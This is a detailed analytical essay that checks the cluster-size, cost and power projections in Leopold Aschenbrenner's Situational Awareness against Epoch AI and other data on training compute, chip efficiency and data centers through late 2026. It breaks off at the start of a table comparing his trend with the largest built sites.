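# Aschenbrenner's projection of AI training clusters, from 100 MW in 2024 to 100 GW in 2030

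## What the table projects and how it bears on the forecast of AGI by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. His June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that the United States should treat both as matters of national security. This would take a great deal of hardware, which he estimated in chapter IIIa, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, with a five-row table of the largest training cluster from 2022 to about 2030.

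### The cluster table

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked together to train one model. Chips differ in computing power, so Aschenbrenner counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.16. The power column is close to facility power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware (IT power) plus cooling and other overhead, usually another 20% to 50%.

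| Year | Size relative to the GPT-4 cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | ~10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | ~100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
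| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The starting point is the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, a run that ended in August 2022. From there Aschenbrenner extends a historical trend of about half an OOM a year, so each row is ten times the one before and comes two years later. Power grows in step with the chips. Cost grows more slowly, because he expects some improvement in FLOP per dollar, the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware buys. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them that a chip or cluster performs each second. FLOP per watt is the matching measure for electricity.)

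His comparisons for the last two rows come from simple arithmetic. A 10 GW cluster running all year uses 87.6 terawatt-hours, a little less than Washington State (about 92) and more than three times as much as Oregon (about 27). A 100 GW cluster uses 876 terawatt-hours, or 20.6% of total US production of about 4,250.

Aschenbrenner captions the table "rough back-of-the-envelope" and repeats the warning in his notes on the cost and power columns. He writes that the trillion-dollar cluster could deliver +4.5 OOMs of computing instead of +4 and still be well within his error bars. That would mean some 300 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100 million in the table. If chips unexpectedly became much more power-efficient, he would expect the same power use and more computing. He also leaves open whether all the chips must be in one place. Spreading a training run over a hundred sites would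 make the power much easier to find.

### The table of world investment

Later in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner gives another table that readers can easily confuse with the cluster table. It covers the world's total annual spending on AI computing, including the chips that run finished models for customers.

| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power as a share of US electricity production | Chips as a share of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
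|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times capacity |

(TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US electricity figure is only a yardstick, since much of the hardware would stand in other countries.)

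Aschenbrenner projects that total investment will double each year while the largest cluster roughly triples in size. He reconciles the two rates by assuming that a few leading labs will own a growing share of the world's chips, so the largest cluster will take a growing share too. By his figures, that cluster's share is 1% to 2% of the year's shipments in 2024 and 100 million chips out of "many" hundreds of millions by 2030.

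Aschenbrenner's investment table covers all AI spending, while his cluster table covers only the largest training cluster, so the two reach the same figures in different years. He expects total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, but a single cluster to cost that much only around 2030. The 2027 investment would be about 3% of US GDP, compared with a peak of 0.4% for the Manhattan and Apollo programs. He expects all AI together to use a fifth of US electricity in 2028, and the largest cluster alone to use that much in 2030. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile in which Stephen Witt counts among Aschenbrenner's successes the prediction that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defense budget by 2027. That success supports the investment table but not the cluster table, because world spending could reach any level in the first without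 anyone building a cluster of the size projected in the second.

### From chips to AGI

Aschenbrenner makes the case for AGI in chapter I, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, and the cluster table supplies one of its inputs. In that chapter he tracks effective compute. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, which equals the cluster's speed times its utilisation times the duration of the run. Effective compute multiplies this by the gains from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations adds one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute without any new chips.

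From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he projects another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5. Since that is roughly the size of the earlier jump, he expects a similar leap in ability, from the high-school student to something that can outperform people with PhDs.

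The range of 3 to 6 OOMs is the sum of his estimates for physical compute and algorithms. For physical compute, he thinks 2 more OOMs are "very likely" by the end of 2027 and something close to 3 is "plausible". For algorithms, he gives a range of 1 to 3, with a best guess of about 2. The "very likely" figure for compute and the best guess for algorithms add up to only 4. To reach 5, physical compute must grow by close to the "plausible" 3 OOMs, algorithms must beat his best guess by a factor of ten, or each must do somewhat better than expected. A total of 4 would fall short of even the low estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would undermine the claim of another jump of the same size.

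Part of the gap comes from imprecise dating. Aschenbrenner puts each trend at about half an OOM a year, so together they add 4 OOMs over the "four years" he counts after GPT-4. But the end of 2027 is about 4.8 years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about 5.3 years after GPT-4's training run ended in August 2022. The two trends would therefore add 4.8 or 5.3 OOMs, which makes the best guess of 5 look reasonable if both hold for the whole period.

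The end of 2027 falls between the 2026 and 2028 rows of the cluster table, so the AGI forecast depends on those two rows. Chapter I of Situational Awareness pairs +2 OOMs of compute with a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and +3 OOMs with one costing $100 billion or more. The table counts chips, however, and ten times the chips gives ten times the training compute only if utilisation and the length of the run stay the same. In chapter IIIa, Aschenbrenner says that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI. He says the trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, or to reach AGI if that proves harder than he expects.

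So the 2030 row could be completely wrong without weakening the forecast of AGI by 2027. If anything, the 2030 cluster depends on progress toward AGI. Aschenbrenner expects AI revenue to pay for each tenfold step. To fund a trillion-dollar cluster, he points to AI that automates a fraction of white-collar work, on which the world spends tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages. AI of that kind is at least well on the way to AGI.

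Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on what he calls "unhobbling", which has no column in any table. The term covers techniques that let a model make better use of the ability it already has, such as reasoning step by step before answering, using software tools, or working on a task for days. He thinks its effect is at least roughly as large as that of the growth in compute, but does not put it on the same scale. In one of his examples, GPT-4's base model scored 5% on a set of agent tasks, and the same base model scored nearly 40% with later training, tools and supporting software. He also speculates that a model able to think usefully for the equivalent of months rather than minutes might gain as much as from 3 OOMs of extra training compute, which is the whole increase from the GPT-4 cluster to the 2028 row. If he is right, AGI could arrive on a smaller cluster than the table projects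 for that year, and a shortfall in cluster size would be weak evidence against the forecast.

The step from OOMs to abilities is the least precise part of the argument. Benchmark progress tracked effective compute closely in the years Aschenbrenner surveys, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are not measurements, and he concedes that the analogy is highly imperfect. He also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall because labs were running out of internet text to train on. He acknowledges that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots and says that the error bars "are large".

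### This decade, or perhaps much later

In an addendum to chapter I, Aschenbrenner explains why he gives so much weight to the 2020s. He once thought it arrogant to single out one decade, and spread his uncertainty over many. He now spreads it over the number of OOMs of effective compute that AGI might require, which nobody knows. Because the world passes through OOMs at a very uneven speed, this gives some decades more probability than others. He expects more than 10 OOMs this decade, while Moore's law for computer chips delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade even in its heyday.

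Let f(x) be the probability density that AGI requires x orders of magnitude (OOMs), and let x(t) be the number of OOMs reached by year t. The chance of AGI per year is then f(x(t)) · x′(t). Where f is flat, this chance is highest when OOMs are being added fastest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 OOMs beyond GPT-4, with every value equally likely. Compute and algorithms together add one OOM a year from 2022 to 2030, and a quarter of an OOM a year after that. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then two-thirds, and the median year is 2028. If AGI instead needs between 6 and 18 OOMs, the chance by 2030 is only one-sixth, and the median moves to 2046. The most likely single years are still 2028 to 2030, because the annual chance drops from about 8% to about 2% once growth slows. Aschenbrenner claims only that the most probable year should be late in this decade,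 and accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median. Even this claim doesn't hold for someone who thinks AGI definitely needs more OOMs than this decade can supply, or that no amount of effective compute is enough.

The 2030 row matters to this argument because it marks the end of the fast growth. Aschenbrenner regards a cluster of $100 billion to $1 trillion as close to the most that companies, or the economy, can afford. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as GDP, or some 2% a year. By then, chip designers will also have made most of the one-time gains from specialising chips for AI, and researchers will have found many of the easier algorithmic improvements. If the scale-up has not produced AGI within five to ten years of 2024, he writes, AGI "might be a long way out".

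### What would count as AGI

Aschenbrenner counts an AI system as AGI if it could fully automate his job or his friends' jobs, that is, "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". He complains that people have lowered the definition to include very good chatbots. He allows that robotics may take longer, and that law or regulation may slow adoption in medicine and elsewhere. Automating research is enough for his purposes, because he thinks millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

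AI had not met that test by late 2026, though it was doing a fast-growing share of the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Its researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

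Aschenbrenner kept to his date in a letter to investors of 24 November 2026, forecasting an automated AI researcher better than any human by the end of 2027 and full superintelligence in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese news report. He put the recent growth of effective compute at about ten times a year, with hardware and algorithms contributing about three times each, the same two trends he used in 2024. He has money at stake in the forecast through his fund, which lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026). In the letter, he also predicts that Anthropic's model Claude will automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind those two figures rather than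 fitting it to data.

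## The growth rate and the number of chips

Aschenbrenner calculates the whole chip column from the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4 and a growth rate of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

OpenAI has never disclosed how many chips it used for GPT-4. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner relies on estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others that it used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. He counts one H100 as two to three A100s, which gives 8,300 to 12,500 H100-equivalents, and rounds this to 10,000. Based on Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training at the time, the ratio is about 3.2 and the cluster had about 7,900 H100-equivalents. This error hardly matters for the projection, because the last row of the table is 10,000 times the first.

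From August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, he adds half an OOM a year, a factor of 3.16:

H100-equivalents in year t ≈ 10,000 × 10^(0.5 × (t − 2022))

Aschenbrenner mentions reports of planned clusters as supporting evidence but does not use them in the calculation. The accuracy of the later rows therefore depends on the accuracy of the growth rate.

### Where half an OOM a year comes from

The rate comes from chapter I of Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner writes that the training compute of frontier AI systems has grown by roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for a decade and a half. His source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI. He also cites its estimates of the training compute for three OpenAI models: about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

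From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew much faster than the trend, at nearly one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Aschenbrenner discounts the early growth because GPT-2 was a small experiment and OpenAI could reach GPT-3's scale by using an entire data center. For GPT-4 it had to build a new and much bigger cluster, as labs have had to do for each larger model since. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew by 0.5 to 0.75 OOM a year between releases, so he extrapolates from the low end of that range.

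Epoch AI's own estimate of the trend is higher than Aschenbrenner's. Using data up to May 2024, a month before his essay came out, Epoch recommended 4x to 5x a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. For frontier models, those in the top ten by training compute at release, it found growth of 4.2x a year after 2018. That rate drops to 3.3x, close to Aschenbrenner's, if the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from before the slowdown. Epoch preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games.

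The difference compounds over the eight years of the table. Growth of 3.16x a year gives a 10,000-fold increase, while 4x a year gives a 65,000-fold increase. If Aschenbrenner had applied even the lower of Epoch's recommended rates to his chip column, the 2030 cluster would have had about 650 million H100-equivalents.

### From training compute to cluster size

But Epoch's trend describes training compute, and the column describes clusters. The two are linked by a formula:

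training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Counting in H100-equivalents combines the first two terms, so the two growth rates match only if the last two terms stay constant.

Take the 2030 row as an example. Suppose 100 million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. They perform 10^8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, so this run would be some 17,000 times larger. (The ratio is above 10,000 mainly because Aschenbrenner rounded the GPT-4 cluster up and because 100 days is probably a little longer than GPT-4's run.)

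If the run lasted 300 days, a cluster a third of the size could do the same work. A lab that lengthens its training runs can therefore increase training compute faster than it adds chips. Labs did this throughout the period from which Aschenbrenner took his trend.

### How fast the clusters themselves grew

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured cluster growth directly, using a dataset they compiled of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time. The researchers fitted regressions to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating, and extended the trends to June 2030.

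| Measure | Growth per year (90% interval) | June 2030, if the trend continues | Aschenbrenner's ~2030 row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2.5x (2.4–2.7x) | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or ~20 million H100-equivalents | ~100 million H100-equivalents |
| Physical chips | 1.6x (1.5–1.8x) | ~2 million | not given |
| Cost | 1.9x (1.8–2.1x) | ~$200 billion, hardware only | $1 trillion or more, whole cluster |
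| Power | 2.0x (1.6–2.2x) | ~9 GW | ~100 GW |

The projection starts from Colossus, a system of 200,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI was running in March 2025. Aschenbrenner's formula, counted from August 2022, also gives about 200,000 H100-equivalents for that month, so the two projections of computing speed agree there and differ only in growth rate. From 2024 to 2030, a cluster grows about 240-fold at 2.5x a year and 1,000-fold at 3.16x a year. At the slower rate, the table's 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 become 24 million in 2030.

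Growth in computing speed came about equally from more chips and from faster ones. If this trend continues, a typical chip in 2030 will be about as fast as ten H100s, so 2 million chips would equal 20 million H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents would be about 10 million physical chips.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the industry will produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. The system they project would need 1% to 27% of them, and Aschenbrenner's cluster would need from 7% to more than 100%. Aschenbrenner puts TSMC's 2024 capacity at about 250,000 silicon wafers a month on its two most advanced processes, with roughly 35 H100s to a wafer. That comes to 105 million H100s a year, just enough for the 2030 cluster if TSMC made nothing else. He expects memory, and the packaging that joins it to chips, to run short before wafers do.

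The 2.5x figure probably understates the growth of the clusters Aschenbrenner had in mind. Pilz and colleagues include government machines, which led the field until 2023 and have grown more slowly since. For company-owned systems alone, the rate is 2.7x a year. It rises to 3.0x if each chip's speed is measured in the fastest training format it supports, which is 8-bit on newer chips. Aschenbrenner does not specify a format for his H100-equivalents. Because labs have moved part of their training to 8-bit, 3.0x is probably the fairest comparison, and it is very close to his 3.16x. That rate would give about 73 million H100-equivalents in 2030. But some of the growth came from the change of format, and labs can't keep halving the number of bits.

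All these rates come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

### Longer training runs

Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year, while clusters have grown 2.5x to 3x. Longer training runs account for most of the gap. The largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which is Epoch's growth rate for frontier models since 2018.

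Pilz and colleagues also tested this using individual training runs. They divided each large model's training compute by the length of its run, assuming 40% utilisation, to estimate the computing speed the run needed. This speed grew 3.4x a year, compared with 3.0x for the largest company-owned systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest runs needed, so the existence of a big cluster is weak evidence that anyone has trained a model on all of it.

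Aschenbrenner's growth rate for clusters is therefore about right, but for a reason he does not give. He used a low figure for the growth of training compute and did not account for longer training runs, and these two errors nearly cancel.

They may not cancel for much longer. A lab that trains one model for a very long time is committed to ageing chips and methods, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. If runs kept lengthening at 1.4x a year, the largest would take 16 months by 2030. In a joint paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch expects the growth in run length to slow to between 10% and 20% a year. To keep training compute growing at 4x to 5x a year, labs would have to expand their clusters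 by 3.3x to 4.5x a year, which is faster than the table projects. Epoch also raises the possibility that training compute will grow more slowly instead.

Labs can also spread a single training run across several data centers, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The largest training run can then exceed the capacity of the largest single data center.

### Training runs since GPT-4

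Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x (0.7 OOM) a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Even the low end is above Aschenbrenner's half OOM a year. But the trend begins well before GPT-4, so it can't show whether growth has kept up since GPT-4.

Estimates for individual models are more useful here. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. That is 24 times GPT-4's training compute, 28 months after GPT-4's release, or almost 0.6 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner's trend implies a factor of 15 over the same period, so the largest runs grew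 faster than his trend up to mid-2025.

OpenAI's training compute grew more slowly than the trend. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4 after almost two years, when the trend implied nine times as much. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI chose a smaller model and put its effort into post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text and other data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a wider pause in the growth of initial training, which it attributes to the time companies needed to build large enough data centers and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

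Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity meanwhile grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and about half of its total compute in 2025 went to serving users. A lab's total capacity can therefore grow by more than an OOM while its largest training run barely grows.

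There is little data on training runs after mid-2025. To stay on the half-OOM trend, a lab would need to complete a run of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, three times the size of Grok 4's. Growth of 5x a year would require about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a run could easily have gone uncounted, because several leading developers disclose too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores instead, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it does not use this method for reasoning models, which now make up most of the frontier models.

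Hardware is no longer the obstacle to a training run that keeps to the trend of half an order of magnitude a year. The largest data center known to Epoch AI in November 2026 had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

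## The cost and power columns

Aschenbrenner works out what the GPT-4 cluster cost and how much power it used, then scales both figures up with the number of chips. For cost, he allows for cheaper computing over time. For power, he uses 1 kW per H100-equivalent in every row.

### The cost of the GPT-4 cluster

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner prices the whole cluster. He calls it a mistake to use the common estimate of about $100 million for training GPT-4, which covers only renting the chips for the length of the run. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, so a lab that wants one has to get it built. Besides the main run, the lab also needs the chips for smaller-scale experiments, failed runs and training other models.

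He gets to roughly $500 million in two ways:

- **From rental prices.** At $1 an hour each, 25,000 A100s cost $219 million a year. That is $438 million over two years and $657 million over three.
- **From purchase prices.** At $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million. He doubles this because the chips are about half the cost of a cluster. The rest goes on networking, power, cooling, the building and staff.

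Doubling the chip cost to estimate the cluster's cost assumes that chips are half the total. In the ownership analysis Aschenbrenner cites, they are only about 40%, which would make the cluster cost $625 million. Excluding the cost of capital raises their share to about half.

Other figures from the period give similar totals. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, put the monthly cost of owning a server with eight H100s at $7,025 for capital and $1,871 for hosting. That is about $1.52 per chip per hour, or $400 million for 10,000 chips over three years. SemiAnalysis later estimated that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 upfront per H100 server, including storage and networking. At that price, the 1,250 servers needed for 10,000 chips would cost $313 million. A building for them would add about $140 million, at the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues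 use, bringing the total to about $450 million. Aschenbrenner's starting point therefore looks sound.

### From $500 million to $1 trillion

The 2030 cluster is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, so at constant prices it would cost $5 trillion. To bring that down to $1 trillion, FLOP per dollar has to improve fivefold. Aschenbrenner says an improvement of about 35% a year would be enough.

At 35% a year, a fivefold gain takes 5.4 years, but the table covers eight. Over eight years the gain would be about 11-fold and the cluster would cost about $450 billion, less than half his figure. The mismatch mostly disappears if the improvement starts in 2024, which is reasonable because he prices the 2022 cluster using what an H100 cost around the time he was writing. Six years at 35% give a sixfold gain and a cost of $830 billion in 2030. The same calculation gives $5 billion for the 2024 cluster,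 $27 billion for 2026 and $150 billion for 2028, all within the ranges in his table.

He expects only modest gains for several reasons. The H100 was about twice as fast as the A100 but cost about twice as much. Counting its support for 8-bit arithmetic, he thinks it may have offered 1.5 times the computing per dollar, after two years of development. He expected a similar 1.5-fold gain from the next chip, the B100, and thought even that was unusually good, probably because Nvidia was pricing it low to crush competitors. AI chips are already highly specialised, and memory and the connections between chips improve more slowly than the chips themselves. Nvidia's profit margins might shrink, which would lower prices, but a shortage could raise them.

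The cost of the data center might rise too, since developers would have to build new power plants instead of buying electricity from existing ones. But Aschenbrenner puts gas-fired plants at under $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion, only a tenth of the budget.

His 35% a year is faster than these reasons support. He cites Epoch AI data showing a gain of less than tenfold in a decade for the best chips, and he expects progress to slow further if anything. A tenfold gain in a decade is 26% a year, while 35% a year would give a 20-fold gain over the same period. Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar for top GPUs doubled every 2.95 years, which is also about 26% a year. At that rate from 2024, the 2030 cluster would cost about $1.2 trillion, which still fits the "$1T+" in his table.

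Chip performance per dollar has since improved faster than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure adjusts for the number of bits in each operation, so none of the gain comes from switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

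If the cost of a whole cluster fell that fast from 2024, the 2030 cluster would cost about $460 billion, or $1 trillion would buy about 220 million H100-equivalents. That larger cluster would be within Aschenbrenner's stated margin of error, since reaching the +4.5 OOMs he allows for would require gains of about 58% a year from 2024.

But chips are only part of a cluster. SemiAnalysis estimates that a system built from Blackwell GB200s costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per chip as an H100 system, including networking and storage. By Nvidia's specifications, each GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. That gives 1.5 times the computing per dollar, the same gain Aschenbrenner expected from the B100, or about 22% a year over the roughly two years between the generations. His 35% falls between this and the 49% for chips alone, and I see no strong case for replacing it.

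### Power per chip

An H100 draws up to 700 W. Aschenbrenner cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 1,400 W once the rest of the data center is included, and rounds down to 1 kW for the table.

The 1,400 W probably comes from *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). To the chip's own 700 W, they add about 575 W for the processors, memory and networking inside each server, and a little over 100 W for storage, management servers and network switches, for a total of 1,389 W. Aschenbrenner describes his figure as including cooling, but the 1,389 W covers only IT equipment. Another 25% for cooling and electrical losses would bring the peak to about 1.7 kW. Epoch AI estimates that a data center's peak facility power is 2.44 times the power of its chips, which also gives about 1.7 kW per chip.

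Patel and colleagues assume that the equipment draws 80% of its rated power on average, which cancels out the 25% added for cooling. So 1.4 kW is a fair estimate of an H100's average draw from the grid, but a developer has to build more capacity than that to cover the peak.

The 10 MW in the table's first row is about half the power that GPT-4's training cluster needed. GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which do less computing per watt than H100s. Nvidia rates an A100 at 400 W, so with Epoch AI's multiplier each one needs almost 1 kW of facility power, and 25,000 of them need 24 MW. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the number of chips at about 20,000, which gives just under 20 MW. The midpoint of the two estimates is 22 MW.

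The bigger problem is that the later rows include no gains in FLOP per watt, apart from rounding 1.4 kW down to 1 kW. Aschenbrenner expects "some gains", but thinks they will be limited once designers have finished specialising chips for AI. Yet according to Pilz and colleagues, the computing that leading AI supercomputers deliver per watt grew 1.34x a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips.

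If that continued from 2024 to 2030, FLOP per watt would improve 5.8-fold. The 100 million H100-equivalents in the last row would then need about 17 GW starting from Aschenbrenner's 1 kW per H100, about 24 GW starting from 1.4 kW, and only about 30 GW even starting from the peak figure of 1.7 kW.

There is a lot of uncertainty in the growth rate:

- The 90% interval of 1.25x to 1.43x a year gives anything from 16 GW to 37 GW, starting from 1.4 kW.
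- Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a slightly faster rate of roughly 40% a year, which would mean 19 GW.
- Pilz and colleagues' own projection for 2030 is less optimistic, and scales up to 45 GW for 100 million H100-equivalents. They fitted the trends for speed, power and efficiency separately, so the three don't quite agree.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate much lower power use. They calculate that a US national project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and run them on 7.4 GW, or 0.27 kW each. From this they conclude that a data center of the size Aschenbrenner expects in about 2028 could train a model roughly an OOM larger than he estimates. However, they multiply the hardware's power by a utilisation of 0.4, which is normal for training, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed can still draw close to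 full power. With the 80% that Patel and colleagues use, the project would need about 15 GW, or 0.55 kW per H100-equivalent.

Aschenbrenner's figure of a fifth of US electricity assumes the cluster draws 100 GW all year. If the cluster peaked at 100 GW and averaged 80% of that, its share would be 16.5%. A cluster that drew 24 GW all year would use 5%.

### Dollars per watt

Aschenbrenner assumes that the cost per unit of computing falls while the power it uses stays constant. The cluster's price per watt must therefore fall too, from $50 in 2022 ($500 million for 10 MW) to $10 in 2030 ($1 trillion for 100 GW), but he gives no reason to expect this.

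The next table assumes that FLOP per watt also improves. Its figures are calculated from Aschenbrenner's chip counts and cost assumptions and do not appear in his essay. Cost starts at $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024 and falls as FLOP per dollar improves by 35% a year.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power at a constant 1 kW each | Power if FLOP per watt improves 1.34x a year from 1.4 kW |
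|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | $5 billion | 100 MW ($50 per watt) | 140 MW ($36 per watt) |
| 2026 | 1 million | $27 billion | 1 GW ($27 per watt) | 0.8 GW ($35 per watt) |
| 2028 | 10 million | $150 billion | 10 GW ($15 per watt) | 4.3 GW ($35 per watt) |
| 2030 | 100 million | $830 billion | 100 GW ($8 per watt) | 24 GW ($34 per watt) |

With both improvements included, the price per watt barely changes, which matches what has happened. In Pilz and colleagues' data, hardware cost and power both roughly double each year. From the H100 to the GB200, cost per chip rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, and power per chip rose by a factor of 1.7, from 700 W to 1,200 W.

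A price of $10 per watt is also implausible in itself. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for 100 GW would alone cost $1 trillion, so the "or more" in Aschenbrenner's cost column would have to cover all of the computing hardware.

Scaling up a real 2024 design gives a simple estimate of the power a $1 trillion cluster would need. Patel and Nishball estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW of IT power and over $4 billion of servers. At the same price per watt, a trillion dollars would buy 250 times as much, or about 37 GW. If the budget also has to cover the facility, at $10 per watt, this falls to 27 GW. Electricity hardly affects the result, because a year's power for the 100,000 chips costs only $124 million.

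Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that labs would use the same power and get more computing. But he says this only of an unexpected breakthrough, and an efficiency gain of 1.34x a year is just the existing trend. His answer would also fit the power column but not the other two. If labs filled 100 GW with chips that had improved at that rate, they would have 410 million H100-equivalents starting from 1.4 kW per chip, or 580 million starting from 1 kW. That is 4.6 to 4.8 OOMs above the GPT-4 cluster, slightly more than his upper figure of 4.5. The chips would cost $3.4 trillion to $4.8 trillion if FLOP per dollar improved by 35% a year.

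The projection's figures fit together more easily if the chip count and cost stay the same and the power is lower. A single cluster of about 100 million H100-equivalents costing about $1 trillion would fit past trends in price and efficiency if it used around 25 to 40 GW. Reaching 100 GW would take roughly three such clusters.

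## The table against the data centers built and planned by December 2026

Since 2024, the largest AI data centers have stayed close to the chip column of Aschenbrenner's table. The next table compares his trend, counted from August 2022, to the largest site by computing power at each date. Epoch AI estimates the site figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator.

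| Date | Aschenbrenner's trend (H100-equivalents) | Largest site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 110,000 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
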